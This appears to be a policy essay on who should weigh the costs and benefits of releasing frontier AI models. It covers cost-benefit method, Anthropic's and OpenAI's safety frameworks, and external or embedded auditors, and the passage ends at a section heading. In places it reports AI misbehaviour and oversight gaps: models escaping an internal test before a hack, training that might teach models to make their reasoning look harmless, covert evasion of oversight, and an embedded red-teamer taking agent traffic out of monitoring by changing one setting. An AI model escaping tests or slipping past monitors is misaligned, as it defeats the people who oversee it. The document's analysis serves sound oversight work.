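# Who Should Weigh the Costs and Benefits of Releasing Frontier AI Models

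## What a cost-benefit account of an AI release contains

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Deploying it means making it available to the public, to selected customers or to staff inside the company that built it. Deployment can speed up research, medicine and software work, but it can also help criminals break into computer networks or bring a biological weapon within reach of more people. Somebody has to judge whether the benefits justify the harms. In 2026 the developer mostly makes that judgement, under safety policies it writes for itself, and it also profits from the release. The main alternatives would give part of the work to outside assessors with access to the company, to a public authority, or to courts and insurers.

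A cost-benefit account compares the gains and losses that people can expect from a decision with those of its alternatives, counting everyone affected. Governments write such accounts before they build roads or adopt rules. Two manuals for public officials, the UK government's *Green Book* (2026) and the White House's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer for US agencies, agree on most of the steps: work out what would happen anyway, list the alternatives, trace the consequences of each, put money values on them where possible, and discount future ones. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) doubt that the method suits frontier AI, where uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to measure. Even so, going through the steps is a good way to find out where two people's assessments of a release diverge.

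### Options and baseline

The account opens with a list of the developer's options, which range from full release to no release and include delay, access for selected users only, and release after more safety work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the useful question is often which release channel fits a model, rather than whether to release it at all. Its example is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Wider access followed, including through an API, which lets customers use a model that runs on someone else's servers. Z.AI waited until after the safety evaluations to publish the weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can then download, run and modify.

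The order matters because a developer can publish weights later but cannot take them back once they are published. For decisions that are hard to reverse, the UK government suggests real options analysis, which puts a value on keeping a choice open while information comes in. Under this approach, a three-month delay gives up three months of benefits but also allows three months of learning, and an account that records only the lost benefits is biased towards releasing too early.

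A cost-benefit account can reach a different answer if it leaves out a release option. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a game between a defender and an adversary who both gain from newer AI. A public release gives the new model to both at once, while a "pre-release" gives it only to the defender and leaves the adversary one generation behind. An analyst who compared only public release with no release would miss this second option. Across upgrades among five models, from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the pre-release was the better choice in 80 to 95 percent of simulated draws, with 150 draws for each upgrade. It did best at the largest jump in offensive ability, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, where defenders had a median head start of 12 rounds of the game. These figures come from a calibrated model, and a real adversary might steal or copy the new system sooner.

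The account should also describe what happens if a model is not released. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally before release, and Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know little about how they decide to do so. A model that is never released may still write code and run experiments inside the company, which carries its own risks, so the costs and benefits of not releasing it may not be zero.

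The baseline is the future the analyst expects if the developer does not release the model. The UK government calls it "business as usual" and requires analysts to keep it in the comparison to the end. Because the baseline is a forecast, it includes changes expected without the release, such as a rival launching a similar model next month.

A model's absolute risk is all the risk it poses, and its marginal risk is the part it adds to the risk from models already available. Suppose the available models create a 2.5 percent yearly chance of a grave cyberattack. A new model would create a 3 percent chance if it were the only one in existence, and the chance with all of them together is also 3 percent. The new model's absolute risk is then 3 percent, and its marginal risk is half a percentage point.

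*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that marginal risk, the increase over a baseline, is usually easier to estimate than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and leave little data. It lists four baselines in use: human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, over dangers that AI creates, such as a system acting outside human control. It adds that analysts should state the increase in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in those from shark attacks.

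Using competitors' models as a baseline creates problems. Microsoft's safety framework considers how much a model adds to tools already available, including open-weight models, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises it for making Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. If each company also includes the models it expects from its rivals, each can justify a reckless release by predicting that the others will be reckless. Small increases in risk also add up. Ten releases that each add half a percentage point of risk add five points in total, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that every model in such a series can look safe while the total becomes unacceptable. The marginal figure is still the right one to use for a single release, because it measures what the decision changes.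 Whether society can accept the total risk is a separate question, which no single developer can settle by assessing its own next model.

### Effects, probabilities and values

The account next lists the release's effects and who bears each one. Those affected fall roughly into three groups: the developer, its users, and third parties who never chose to deal with either. Tse and colleagues list benefits of open weights that a sales forecast would leave out, including outside scrutiny, safety research that needs direct access to a model's parameters, and versions in languages that commercial developers neglect. The costs include external harms, which are losses that fall on people outside a transaction and that the parties to it do not pay for. For example, when a fraudster subscribes to a model and uses it to empty a stranger's bank account, the stranger bears the loss and the developer keeps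 the subscription fee.

The analyst also has to decide whose losses count. The UK government normally counts only effects on UK residents. That may be adequate for a road bypass, but a frontier model has users and victims in most countries, and a national account of its release could leave most of them out.

Few of the harms are certain, so the account needs probabilities. The expected value of an uncertain outcome is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. A 6 percent chance of a disaster that costs $100 billion, with a 94 percent chance of no harm, has an expected cost of $6 billion, although the actual cost will be either zero or $100 billion. Engineers often summarize uncertain costs with a P90 figure, the level that costs have a 90 percent chance of not exceeding, but for this disaster the P90 is zero. The UK government warns that P90 values and confidence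 intervals often fail to capture rare, extreme losses.

To add up different kinds of effects, analysts then convert them into money where they can. Where they cannot, the UK government tells them to measure the effect in another unit, such as the number of people affected, or, failing that, to describe it in words. It treats effects on national security as generally impossible to price, which is a large exception in the case of AI. Effects without a price are listed beside the total, and the decision-maker has to weigh them by judgement.

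Discounting gives less weight to effects the later they arrive. The standard British rate is 3.5 percent a year for the first 30 years, so that £1,000 of benefit in year five counts as £842 today. Effects on life and health get a lower rate, 1.5 percent, because the value of an extra year of life does not fall as people grow richer. Neither figure is a law of nature: HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) followed concerns that several stakeholders had raised about the approach. In symbols, if B and C are the expected benefits and costs in year t, and r is the discount rate, the net present social value of an option is

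NPSV = Σ (B<sub>t</sub> − C<sub>t</sub>) / (1 + r)<sup>t</sup>

The total covers every year the analyst considers. Based on the figures used, an option with a positive total leaves society better off than the baseline. The analyst prefers the option with the highest total unless the unpriced effects are reason to choose another.

The usual defence for letting one person's gain offset another's loss is the hypothetical compensation test, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* traces the test to a 1939 note by the economist Nicholas Kaldor. Roy Harrod had argued that the repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain, benefited the community more than it hurt the landlords only if one treated everyone as equal in some sense. Kaldor answered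 that one need not compare people's happiness, only ask whether the gainers could more than make good the loss. The test compares only the size of gains and losses, so a dollar counts the same whoever holds it, unless the analyst applies distributional weights, which make a dollar count for more when a poorer person gains or loses it.

Last, the analyst changes the assumptions to see whether the ranking of options holds. A switching value is the value an assumption would have to reach for another option to become the best. It is often more useful than the total, because people who cannot agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above or below the switching value.

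### One release in two ledgers

A hypothetical developer has a new model and three options. The figures below are in billions of dollars, relative to a baseline in which the model is neither released nor used. Profit is what the developer earns before paying for any harm.

| | Full release | Restricted access | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Benefit to users | 3 | 2 | 0 |
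| Expected harm to third parties | −6 | −1 | 0 |
| **Society's total** | **−1** | **1.5** | **0** |
| **Developer's total** | **1.5** | **at most 0.5** | **0** |

Under full release, the developer expects to pay $0.5 billion of the $6 billion of harm through lawsuits and settlements, and so keeps $1.5 billion. Society's total excludes this payment because it moves money from the developer to the victims without reducing the harm. The other $5.5 billion of harm is external, meaning that the developer does not pay for it. The developer therefore ranks full release first, restricted access second and no release last, while for society restricted access is best and full release is worst. Both rankings use the same estimates and differ only in whose gains and losses they include.

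The choice of options matters as much. If the account compares only full release and no release, the best result for society is zero, and the account misses the possible $1.5 billion gain from restricted access. Restricted access also passes the compensation test, since the winners gain $2.5 billion and could cover third parties' $1 billion loss. But they may well not do so, which would leave third parties $1 billion worse off under the option the account recommends.

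Making the developer pay for all the harm would not fix the ranking either. The developer would then lose $4 billion from full release. It would also lose half a billion from restricted access, because it would bear the whole $1 billion of harm while users kept their $2 billion of benefit. It would release nothing unless it could charge users more.

Now suppose the harm is the $100 billion disaster from before, with a probability of 6 percent under full release and 1 percent under restricted access. Full release is better than no release if its probability of disaster is below 5 percent, and better than restricted access only if that probability is below 3.5 percent. Two careful experts who estimate it at 6 percent and 3 percent would therefore recommend different options, and there is so little data on such events that it would be hard to show either of them wrong.

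Timing can affect the result as much as probability. If the benefits arrive now and any disaster would occur in 20 years, a discount rate of 3.5 percent reduces the expected harm of full release from $6 billion to about $3 billion. Full release and restricted access then have almost equal expected net benefits, at about $2 billion each. At 1.5 percent, the rate for lives and health, restricted access is again better, with a net benefit of $1.8 billion compared with $0.5 billion for full release.

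The choice of baseline also changes the total, and it is easy to abuse. If a rival is about to release a similar model that would cause $4 billion of the $6 billion of harm anyway, the developer can fairly count only the remaining $2 billion, and full release then appears to bring society a gain of $3 billion. But the rival's model would also have served many of the same users. If it would have supplied $2 billion of their $3 billion of benefit, the gain falls to $1 billion, and it falls further if some of the developer's profit would otherwise have gone to the rival. Subtracting the $4 billion also assumes that the rival's harm would happen in full and that the two models' harms overlap. Williams and colleagues point out that some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users, and that criminals may do more damage with two models together than with either alone.

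### Preparer, reviewer and decider

A preparer drafts the account, a reviewer checks it, and a decider acts on it. Public administration separates at least the preparer from the decider. The UK government, for example, asks officials for objective and impartial advice and leaves decision makers to balance the costs and benefits. For most frontier models, one company fills all three roles, though it may assign them to different teams.

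Most reform proposals change who fills only one of the three roles of drafting the account, reviewing it and deciding on release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor had requested, recommended ways to verify developers' safety claims and risk assessments independently. That would change who reviews the account, but the developer would still draft it and make the decision. A licensing authority would take over the decision, but it might well rely on a file that the developer had prepared. Liability and insurance can leave all three roles inside the company and instead raise the $0.5 billion that it expects to pay.

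The preparer, the reviewer and the decider each have a different kind of power. A reviewer with access to the test results can find an error in the 6 percent figure, but has no say over the release unless the decider listens. The preparer chooses which options the file lists, a power that is harder to see from outside. If a public authority has a full veto in the invented case but its file lists only full release and no release, it will refuse the release. That decision is correct on the figures it has, but society will go without the $1.5 billion that restricted access would have brought.

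## The case for leaving the account to the developer

The best argument for leaving the account with the developer starts with the developer's wider range of options. An authority can approve or refuse a proposed release, but the developer can also redesign the product. For example, Anthropic released what was then its most capable model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it.

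The developer also holds evidence that nobody else has. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that the reasoning its models write out before they answer had leaked into the process that calculates their training rewards. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's estimates that the leak affected 0.2 percent of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.1 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. Safety staff read this reasoning for signs of trouble, and a model that earns rewards for how its reasoning looks may learn to make it look harmless. An outsider with ordinary access to the models would have had little chance of finding the leak.

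Companies can act quickly too. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A government agency that wanted to impose the same pause might first have to find legal authority for it and write a regulatory impact analysis.

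Finally, when a company publishes its plans, staff and outsiders can hold it to them. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a target date of 1 January 2027 for matching or beating the participants in its bug bounty, who earn rewards for finding ways round its chemical and biological safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on 6 October 2026. The company itself judged whether it had succeeded, but anyone could read the target beforehand.

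For these reasons, the developer is a natural choice to prepare the account. Whether it should also decide on release depends on how it weighs its own gains against other people's losses. Anthropic is a useful test case because its policy requires it to put that weighing in writing.

### Anthropic's policy, from draft to approval

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. Its four main concerns are known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. It does not cover harms such as fraud and lost jobs, so any account written under it will include only some of the harms.

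GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, for example if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In other cases, it has to judge whether the benefits of going ahead are worth the risk.

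That judgement appears in a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each release. The report covers all the company's public models and any internal ones whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has already reported on. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, the policy requires it to publish an analysis of the model's risks but not of its benefits. A model can therefore be on sale for months before the company says publicly whether its benefits justify its risks.

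Each report first describes which threats the company considered and why, the results of its tests, and the safeguards in place. Anthropic then states the absolute risk that remains for each threat and gives an overall assessment. It commits to acknowledging a significant absolute risk even when its models add little to the risk other developers' models already pose. In the risk-benefit determination, the company explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks it has identified and, if so, why. The policy does not require figures, a list of alternatives, or a breakdown of who gains and who loses. The report also reviews earlier decisions, including decisions to use new models internally.

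Anthropic must analyse benefits in more depth only when it finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high absolute risk and defends its decision to continue partly by arguing that its marginal risk is small. It must then compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its conclusion, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

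Anthropic's experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then make the final decision on the report and any plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the directors, have a larger role in some cases.

| Situation | Who approves the report | Does the policy require outside review? |
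|---|---|---|
| Ordinary report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board and the Trust | No |
| Marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead | The board and the Trust must also approve | Not for this reason alone |
| The report covers "highly capable" models and the public version has significant redactions | As for an ordinary report | Yes, by at least one reviewer |
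| The Trust asks for a review | As for an ordinary report | Yes, in public or in private |

The approval rule for marginal risk is sensible. A company under commercial pressure will find "others would do it anyway" an attractive argument, so it is reasonable to ask people further from the business to agree. But somebody has to decide whether marginal risk played a major role, and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

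The trigger for outside review is narrow because it depends on a model being highly capable. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has roughly doubled in pace and automated research is a plausible cause. A model that gave a terrorist group serious help with a pathogen would not meet that definition, even if the company had redacted much of the evidence. Timing also weakens the check. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then the chief executive may already have approved the report.

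The policy also gives employees a role. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted report, staff can report breaches anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. The employees who read the full report know the business and can tell when a public version is misleading. They also depend on the company for their pay, and many presumably own shares in it.

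### The February determination

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 was the first under the new policy. It runs to more than 90 pages with appendices, but the risk-benefit determination takes up two sentences and includes no figures for either risks or benefits. In the first sentence, the company says it believes that the risks are low for each of its main threats, with a caveat about speeding up AI development in general. In the second, it says that its development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do several potentially beneficial things.

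Anthropic expressed its risk ratings in words. It rated the risk from automated research very low, and the risks from sabotage by its models and from familiar chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel weapons low, with substantial uncertainty. Some of these ratings relied heavily on staff opinion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the finding on automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

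Anthropic argues that being at the frontier lets a developer do three kinds of good that it could not do otherwise. It can direct AI towards valuable uses. Anthropic's examples include research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days and discounts of 70 to 75 percent for nonprofits. It can also make safety practices easy enough for competitors to copy, as with Anthropic's published methods for testing models and blocking misuse. And it can inform governments and the public with credibility it would not have as an outsider. The company says that if it left the frontier, it would lose an opportunity that is hard to replicate.

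In this argument, Anthropic counts only what it adds beyond the industry as a whole, so it does not claim credit for everything useful that people do with AI. That is the right baseline for a single company's decision.

A bigger problem is that the argument compares only two options, Anthropic staying at the frontier and Anthropic leaving it. Nobody needed to choose between those to decide how to release Opus 4.6, the company's leading model at the time. Anthropic could have stayed at the frontier while delaying the model, restricting some of its abilities or offering it to fewer customers. As with the invented release in the previous section, an account that compares only the extremes can miss the best option.

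The benefits also depend on the company's commercial success. If society gains because Anthropic remains a leading developer, nearly every profitable release helps to secure that gain, and the test becomes hard to fail. Anthropic writes that it would not preserve its position at all costs, but it does not specify in the determination what cost would be too high.

Anthropic accepts that its work may help other developers build powerful systems sooner, because they can train on its models' outputs, learn from its methods, or use its sales to attract investment. Faster progress would leave less time for safety research and regulation, but the company suggests it might also preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states. Anthropic does not know whether the net effect is good or bad, and this may well be the company's largest effect. If a large effect could be either good or bad, an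 account of costs and benefits cannot reach a confident total, even when the direct risks are small.

One can fairly defend the two sentences as proportionate to the risk. Anthropic wrote that it would say more about benefits if risks rose, and an analyst need not estimate every benefit of an activity that does almost no harm. But the word "low" is too vague. A 0.1 percent chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is low by most people's standards, yet its expected cost is $10 billion. Anyone weighing the risk against a benefit needs to know roughly what probability and loss the company had in mind.

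### August: a higher risk and the same conclusion

The risk ratings rose over the following months. When it assessed Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models, and said it would need to work faster on safeguards to keep risks low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026, which covers the period up to 15 July, raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from very low to low. Anthropic later explained that it had become less certain after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company also believed AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

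The case for a low rating became more formal. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains how Anthropic divides misalignment into three types: the kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that would appear across many situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular ones. For each type i, the risk is the probability that it occurs (p), times the expected harm if it does (h), times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent (u):

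R = Σ p<sub>i</sub> × h<sub>i</sub> × u<sub>i</sub>

Anthropic assigns known misalignment a high probability, having already observed it, but expects it to do little catastrophic harm. It assigns unknown misalignment a low or very low probability. That second estimate depends largely on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight without being noticed. If the models lack this ability, monitoring that finds no problems is good evidence of safety, but monitoring would also find no problems if a model could hide its behaviour. The formula makes it easier to see where a critic disagrees, but its inputs are still mostly words such as "low" and "somewhat low", so it can't be used to calculate a numerical risk.

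Mowshowitz lists the benefits that Anthropic claimed in August, including its long delay before widening access to Mythos Preview, its refusal to allow certain uses in surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for state safety laws, and its publication of what it learns about risk. Several of these are forms of restraint, which are benefits only if a less careful company would otherwise lead the field. The claim therefore depends on a forecast about competitors.

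Anthropic again concluded that its work passed the cost-benefit test, although one risk rating had risen and the company had become less sure of its evidence. That conclusion could be correct if the benefits had also grown, or if they had already exceeded the risks by a wide margin. The February determination did not state how high the risk would have to be to change the conclusion, so readers could not judge in advance whether a rise of this size should matter.

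Anthropic has some of the numbers it would need. In its August discussion of novel biological weapons, as Mowshowitz recounts, it multiplied rough probabilities of an attempt, of success and of use. It treated 1 in 50 per decade, or 0.2 percent a year, as a high estimate for the whole sequence. It also noted that a 1 percent yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. It still lacks an estimate of how much its own models add to that danger.

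There are figures for benefits as well. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) states that security workers used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and that the World Health Organization's Africa office can now write its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, which used to take up to a day. To use these figures in an account, an analyst would have to estimate what attacks the repairs prevented and how many of the flaws people would have found with another company's model. This is difficult, but no more difficult than estimating the chance of a pandemic.

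The August report also revealed an internal system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release it, though staff used it heavily for coding, data generation and agentic tasks. It was somewhat more capable overall than Mythos 5. By Mowshowitz's account, it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5.

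Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions that it never means to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Mowshowitz can think of several good reasons to keep the model internal, including specialization, danger, and a wish not to speed up rivals, but Anthropic has not said that any of them applied. The decision not to release it is therefore weak evidence that the company gives up profitable releases when the risks are too high.

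Withholding Model 2 from release did not remove the risk, because Anthropic was already using it internally. The company's misalignment analysis is largely about such internal use. Thieves might also steal the model. Anthropic was in an unusually strong position to compare the research benefits of Model 2 with these dangers, since it received most of the benefits itself. Many of the people a serious failure would harm had never heard of the model until August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

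### OpenAI's limit on risk, and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, judges a release by its risk of severe harm and does not count its benefits in its favour. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model has High capability if it could widen existing routes to such harm, and Critical capability if it could open new ones. Before OpenAI deploys a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, the requirement also applies during development.

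A limit on the probability of disaster can lead to different decisions than a cost-benefit account. In the previous section's invented example, the disaster would cause a $100 billion loss, and its probability is 6 percent under full release and 1 percent under restricted access. A 2 percent limit would rule out full release and allow restricted access, and a cost-benefit account gives the same answer. But the limit would also allow a release with a 1 percent chance of disaster and only $500 million of benefits, which would leave society $500 million worse off in expectation. It would forbid a release with a 3 percent chance of disaster and $10 billion of benefits, which would leave society $7 billion better off in expectation.

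A limit on risk has an advantage that the arithmetic does not capture. A company that wants to release a model can nearly always think of more benefits, but under OpenAI's rule those benefits cannot justify the release. The word "sufficiently" still leaves some discretion, because somebody has to decide how much risk is small enough, and that is hard to do without some idea of what would be gained by taking it. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then say publicly that it is doing so and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, so marginal risk matters here as well.

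GPT-6 Astra was a demanding test of the rule. Axios reported that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the model's release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The company had also paused training runs for two weeks, which Mowshowitz lists among its responses to failures that had led to a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI released Astra in September with a Critical rating for cybersecurity and restricted access. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

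The episode supports part of the case for developers. OpenAI slowed down before release and had options between a full launch and no launch, which is what a good account should encourage. The episode also shows that a model with the highest danger rating could still be released once OpenAI was satisfied with its own safeguards. By choosing who got access, the company also decided who would get the benefits, although its rule does not include benefits.

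Meta and Google fall somewhere between these two approaches. When Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, it said that it would consider both benefits and risks in decisions about development and release. Under the framework, Meta stops development if it finds a critical risk that it cannot reduce, and withholds a model while the risk is high, so benefits can matter only within those limits. When Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, it warned that stronger safeguards could slow innovation and reduce access, and called for balancing those effects against the reduction in risk. Under the February 2025 version, a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability can go on general release only after a body within the company accepts the safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable. Neither framework, in these versions, required a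 public statement like Anthropic's that benefits justify the risks. Readers can dispute how a company weighs benefits against risks only if the company publishes its judgment, as Anthropic did in its two sentences.

### The company as judge of its own case

The obvious objection is that the developer has a stake in the answer. Anthropic's stake grew in November 2026, when it first sold shares to the public, raising more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026). A day earlier, critics had published a statement on the company's risk-taking, which now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. A public finding that Anthropic's models fail a societal cost-benefit test would now cost its shareholders a great deal. Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to much of the August report, writes that the company obviously cannot be objective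 on this point.

The company also writes the rules it applies. Its policy has had nine versions as of version 3.4, five of them in 2026, and Anthropic has published a record of the changes since 2023. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. In the revised policy it extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed work. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that one of its security standards had to stop. Other changes have made the policy stricter. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers.

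Each of these changes may have been reasonable, but together they limit how far anyone can hold the company to its commitments. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Anthropic or another leading developer would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects these companies to act on an obvious danger that their rules had missed. If that is right, the public is relying on the judgement of a few executives, and the documents mainly show how those executives think.

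Defenders of the company can point to what it has disclosed against its own interest. In its August report, it revealed the leak of reasoning into training, an employee's unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources, and repeated training on transcripts it had meant to exclude. It also disclosed a gap in the filters against biological weapons, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treated as the most serious matter in the document. A company that cared only about its reputation would have kept much of this quiet. These disclosures are good evidence that people at Anthropic take the reports seriously.

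Candour about mistakes is weaker evidence that the reports are complete. A company that discloses voluntarily can decide how much to report. The company chose which failures to publish, and Mowshowitz notes that it described them as a representative sample. After Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three security incidents, a member of Congress asked for details. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office lists questions that the company had not fully answered, including whether there were other incidents. Candour also does not remove the conflict of interest, since a company can report every failure accurately and still overvalue the benefits of its own success.

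The November pause is stronger evidence, because it could cost the company money, and Amodei announced it 11 days after the share sale. But the company imposed the pause on itself and can also lift it. The pause applied to general release, so it would not have affected an internal system such as Model 2.

Anthropic does not defend the present arrangement as permanent. It writes in its policy that the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers, deciding who must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough. Until such bodies exist, the company suggests, auditors and standards organizations could review these arguments under voluntary agreements. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to require developers of the most capable models to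 test for catastrophic risks, use external evaluators, disclose the results and answer to the government.

This position is consistent with the reasons the company gave for dropping its promise to pause. If a careful company that acts alone only loses ground to careless ones, then rules that bind all of them would let it be careful while losing less ground. The position also narrows the case for the developer. Superior knowledge and the power to change the product are good reasons for the company to draft the account, whoever else is involved. The case for letting it also approve the account rests mostly on speed and on no one else being ready to do it.

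## The case for outside assessors with access to the company

Developers have the best evidence about their models, but they also have a stake in what it shows. One remedy is to bring in assessors who do not share that stake. An outside assessor examines a developer's models, practices or claims without working for the developer, and an embedded assessor does so from inside the company, with access like that of its staff. The public can rely on these assessors only if they see non-public information and control what they publish about it. Without that information, they cannot tell what the company left out, and if they need its permission to publish, readers get little more than the company's word, however much the assessors saw.

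Until recently, most assessors tested a nearly finished model through an external connection. But the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face began when OpenAI models escaped from an internal test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company runs its models, such as whether its monitoring covers all of them.

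### What the two main proposals ask for

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) take financial auditing as their main model. A financial auditor reads a company's private books and publishes an opinion that investors can use. An AI auditor would likewise verify a developer's safety and security claims, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They argue that publishing more documents would not be enough, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

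The auditor would examine the whole company as well as its products. The evidence could include the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, so that readers know how far to trust a conclusion. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues set as the near-term goal for leading developers, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

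Nobody can yet deliver the top two levels, partly because it is hard to prove that a company has shown the auditor everything that matters. An engineer can disable a safety feature with a small change, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and the files the auditor receives may not show either act.

Under this proposal, the full audit goes to the board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. The company may publish a summary, which the auditor attests is fair, and disputes over redactions go to arbitration.

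In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that assessors work inside the company continuously, with the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or as senior alignment researchers. The company would grant requests for more information by default and explain any refusal. The assessors would write a detailed public report themselves at least once a quarter. The company could redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information from the report, but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the assessors would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

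The company would also have to name a senior employee to review the findings and oversee its response. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and in exceptional cases to the government. The company would publish which recommendations it accepts, with a plan for carrying them out, and report on its progress.

Charnock and colleagues draw on a trial in March 2026, when the nonprofit evaluator METR placed one person inside Anthropic for three weeks to attack the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. The evaluator found that monitoring covered only traffic labelled as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic and took it out of monitoring. METR thought this flaw would be very hard to spot without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another bug, which had left some agents unmonitored, within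 24 hours of hearing about it. But METR's public report described no formal procedure for cases where the company declined to act.

A second visit was harder. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

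### What the companies have agreed to

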